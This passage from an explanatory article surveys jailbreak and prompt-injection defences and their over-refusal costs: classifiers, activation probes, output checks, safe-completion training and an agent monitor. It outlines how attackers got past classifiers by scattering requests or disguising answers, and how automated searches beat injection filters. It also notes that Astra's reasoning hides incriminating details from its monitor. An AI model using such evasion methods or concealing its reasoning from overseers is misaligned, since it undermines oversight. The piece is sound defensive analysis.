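GPT-Red needed about as much reinforcement learning as a production model, and testing also takes a lot of compute. One part of the automated red teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. That estimate covers only Astra's side of the conversations, not the attackers'.

Defenses against these attacks make models refuse more harmless requests in some areas. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall than its predecessors while handling harmful ones more safely. In biology, however, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on handling severe requests safely (0.998 versus 0.943) but lower on answering benign ones (0.978 versus 0.989).

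The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a larger drawback when it tested Astra with the model's other safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. But Astra also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1% for Sol. If 1 in 10,000 biology requests were malicious, Astra would refuse about 2,200 more benign requests than Sol for each additional malicious request it refused. This ratio would be much lower on a topic where malicious requests were more common.

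### Checking the answer

An implicit request can hide its purpose from an input filter, but a useful answer usually has to state what the attacker wants to know, so a check on the answer has more information to use. The layered defence by Bayoumi and colleagues combines changes to the prompt with such a check, in which the model rereads its own answer. An attacker with ten attempts still achieved 45.0% of harmful goals against this defence on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama.

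The researchers measured wrong refusals using 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The last two columns of the table divide each defence's reduction in the adaptive attacker's success rate by its increase in wrong refusals, both in percentage points. The Llama column is calculated from the published rates.

| Defence | Wrong refusals, Qwen | Wrong refusals, Llama | Points gained per point lost, Qwen | Points gained per point lost, Llama |
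|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.0% | | |
| Self-reminder | 10.8% | 22.8% | 11.7 | 2.1 |
| Spotlighting | 12.4% | 13.6% | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Layered | 19.6% | 25.6% | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Bayoumi and colleagues conclude from the Qwen results that each gain in robustness brings more extra refusals as defences are added. Llama doesn't show the same pattern, and the striking 11.7 for the self-reminder on Qwen depends on only three extra refusals among the 250 prompts. On Llama, the layered defence may not beat the self-reminder, because its 4.7-point lead could be due to chance.

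The check on the answer caused only 16 of the layered defence's 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. The changes to the prompt caused the rest. The check needs one extra call to the model, which returns a single word. But it can't begin until the model has finished its answer, so users can't read the text as it is generated. It also depends on how well the model recognises harm in its own writing.

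#### Reading the answer together with the question

A filter that reads only the answer can miss a prearranged code, such as "blue" for the boathouse. Anthropic's first published classifiers had this weakness because they checked the user's message and the model's answer separately for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

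Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways attackers got past that design. Some scattered the pieces of a request through a long harmless text, and others had the model write its answer in a disguised form. Disguises also leave the attacker with less accurate answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks.

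The researchers address this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. This exposes the classifier to the attacker's text, which Bayoumi and colleagues deliberately kept from their reviewer. Anthropic's classifier may be harder to manipulate because the company trained it for this one job, whereas the reviewer in the layered defence is an ordinary chat model.

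Anthropic then paid people to attack four versions of the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table shows the amount of computation used relative to the oldest design.

| Design | Computing | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
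|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last design the most robust, but its single vulnerability in 198,000 queries is weak evidence for that. At the oldest design's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs combined had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate. This is stronger evidence for reading question and answer together, although the protected models and the payments to attackers also differed between tests.

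In about 1,700 hours of final testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in such detail. Nobody in the paid programme had found one for the two-classifier design either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Someone could still find one for the newest design.

#### Why the newest version is so cheap

The system saves compute by running a compute-heavy classifier only on traffic that a lighter one has flagged. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. In the newest version, about 5.5% of traffic gets the second check.

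The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed. At each token *t*, the probe multiplies the activations *ψ*ₜ by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*, which gives the score

*z*ₜ = *w* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*.

In an example based on an open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

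Training the probe is harder than running it, because the labels cover whole conversations. Suppose the party assistant tells a long, innocent story and names the boathouse at the end. The label says "harmful", but most of the story isn't, and ordinary training would push the probe to suspect innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues first smooth the scores by averaging them over 16 tokens, then weight the loss at each token by

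exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/*τ*),

where *z* now stands for the smoothed score and *τ* controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. If *τ* is 1, and the score is −2 during the story and 3 at the boathouse, the weights for those two tokens are 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe therefore learns almost entirely from the part that gives the venue away. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

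Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because their mistakes overlapped less. Karne found that filters built on activations missed most indirect requests, but those filters judged only the request, while the probe also monitors the answer as the model writes it.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may be refused more often than the overall rate of 0.05%. That rate is far below the original 0.38%, but the improvement is smaller than it seems because Anthropic's later version of the old design had already reached 0.073%. The newest design also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

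OpenAI added activation classifiers to its safeguards with GPT-5.6. It says that the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The increase could come from better detection or just from broader blocking. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction for harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

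#### Filters that adaptive attackers beat

Four stand-alone filters for prompt injection did much worse against Nasr and colleagues' automated search, which got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The search could see each filter's confidence score, which an attacker can use to check whether a change has helped even when the filter still blocks the prompt. These filters were mostly small models trained on known attacks, so the results are weak evidence about Anthropic's larger ones. But Anthropic's paid attackers may have had a harder task than the search did.

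Nasr and colleagues also tested MELON, which checks an agent's actions by running it a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral task. If the agent tries to take the same actions again, they probably come from an instruction in the material it is reading. The second run requires more computation. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with information about its design.

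### Training for safe partial answers

Training can also focus on the answer instead of the request. Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to comply or refuse based on whether a request seems harmful, so an attacker who disguises a harmful request can get a full answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which reduces the reward in proportion to how harmful the answer is and increases it if the answer helps the user, either directly or by pointing to a safe alternative.

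An assistant trained in this way wouldn't have to work out why a guest wants an address for the taxi driver. It could suggest asking the host to book the taxi, which would help an honest guest without revealing the address. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with the older o3, which had learned to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and much more helpful, and its mistakes were less severe.

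The method reduces over-refusal, so it inconveniences users less than most defences do. But it works only if the model correctly identifies which details are dangerous. Judging each answer on its own also can't stop a user from collecting safe-looking partial answers in separate conversations and combining them.

### Using the rest of the conversation and the account's history

A safeguard can notice such a pattern only by connecting the conversations. OpenAI's safety context system combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. When the company tested it on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where single messages usually reveal little, Astra did significantly better than its predecessor.

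The system also treats suspicious accounts more strictly. For these, Astra refuses most dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally answer, and the monitoring software considers more context. Limiting the stricter treatment to these accounts reduces the number of legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is malicious, and malicious accounts are 50 times as likely as others to be flagged. About 1 flagged account in 200 is then malicious. A filter that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones would block about 2 legitimate requests for each malicious one among flagged accounts, compared with 105 among all accounts.

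On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of about four-fifths in the share not refused. This is Astra's best-known robustness figure, but it isn't evidence for using context across conversations, because OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement and lists that use of context as a separate measure.

Much of the burden of Astra's restrictions falls on security professionals without special access. OpenAI tested whether its models would help defenders show that a vulnerability is exploitable, which they often need to do before deciding what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders. Sol completed 5% and 90%, so most of this gap existed before Astra.

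Linking conversations also reduces privacy, because somebody has to keep a record that connects them. Without such a record, OpenAI's monitor of Astra's actions is less able to intervene. The monitor looks for signs that an agent is exceeding the user's instructions, as an agent might after reading a planted command, and it can normally pause the agent's work. But some requests from other companies' software carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can check them but can't link them into one conversation or stop that conversation automatically.

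This monitor reads the agent's private reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that running it on all of Astra's public work with tools takes significant computing power. The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up every step, so the agent can do harm before the monitor reacts. It may also interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. Astra's reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than Sol's was, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating details.

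### Can defenders keep pace with attackers?

Wallace and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to improve together, because a stronger model gives the next attacker more to learn from and a stronger attacker provides better training for the next model. Their results fit this so far, as GPT-Red's success rate in the replica of the competition fell with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. A developer's attacker can also use information that outsiders don't have, such as the target's private reasoning.

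The pessimistic view is that each fix only moves the weakness elsewhere. OpenAI's work on Astra gives this some support. Tests of old jailbreaks found no significant relapses, but searches for new techniques turned up more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which OpenAI then had to fix. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's tests, so robustness doesn't always carry over to the next release. Automated attackers also miss weaknesses that people find. On a selection of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while a crowd of human attackers succeeded in all of them.

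New jailbreaks alone can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them. It depends on whether an attacker the defender hasn't trained against has to work harder each time. Gray Swan's test comes closest to measuring this, and its success rate for attacks fell by about two-thirds from Sol to Astra. That is real progress against prompt injection, and more than one would expect if fixes only moved the weakness. But this is a single comparison between two models, and it used a fixed set of attacks that weren't adapted to Astra.

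Keeping pace will probably be harder with implicit jailbreaks, because this kind of training needs a reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded. For many prompt injections, a program can check whether the agent sent the email or revealed the secret number. A program can also check the party assistant's reply for the word "boathouse", so an attacker and the assistant could practise against each other indefinitely. But if the assistant recommends a tram stop instead, a judge has to decide whether that gave away the venue. Whenever the judge is wrong, both the attacker and the assistant learn from a false result.
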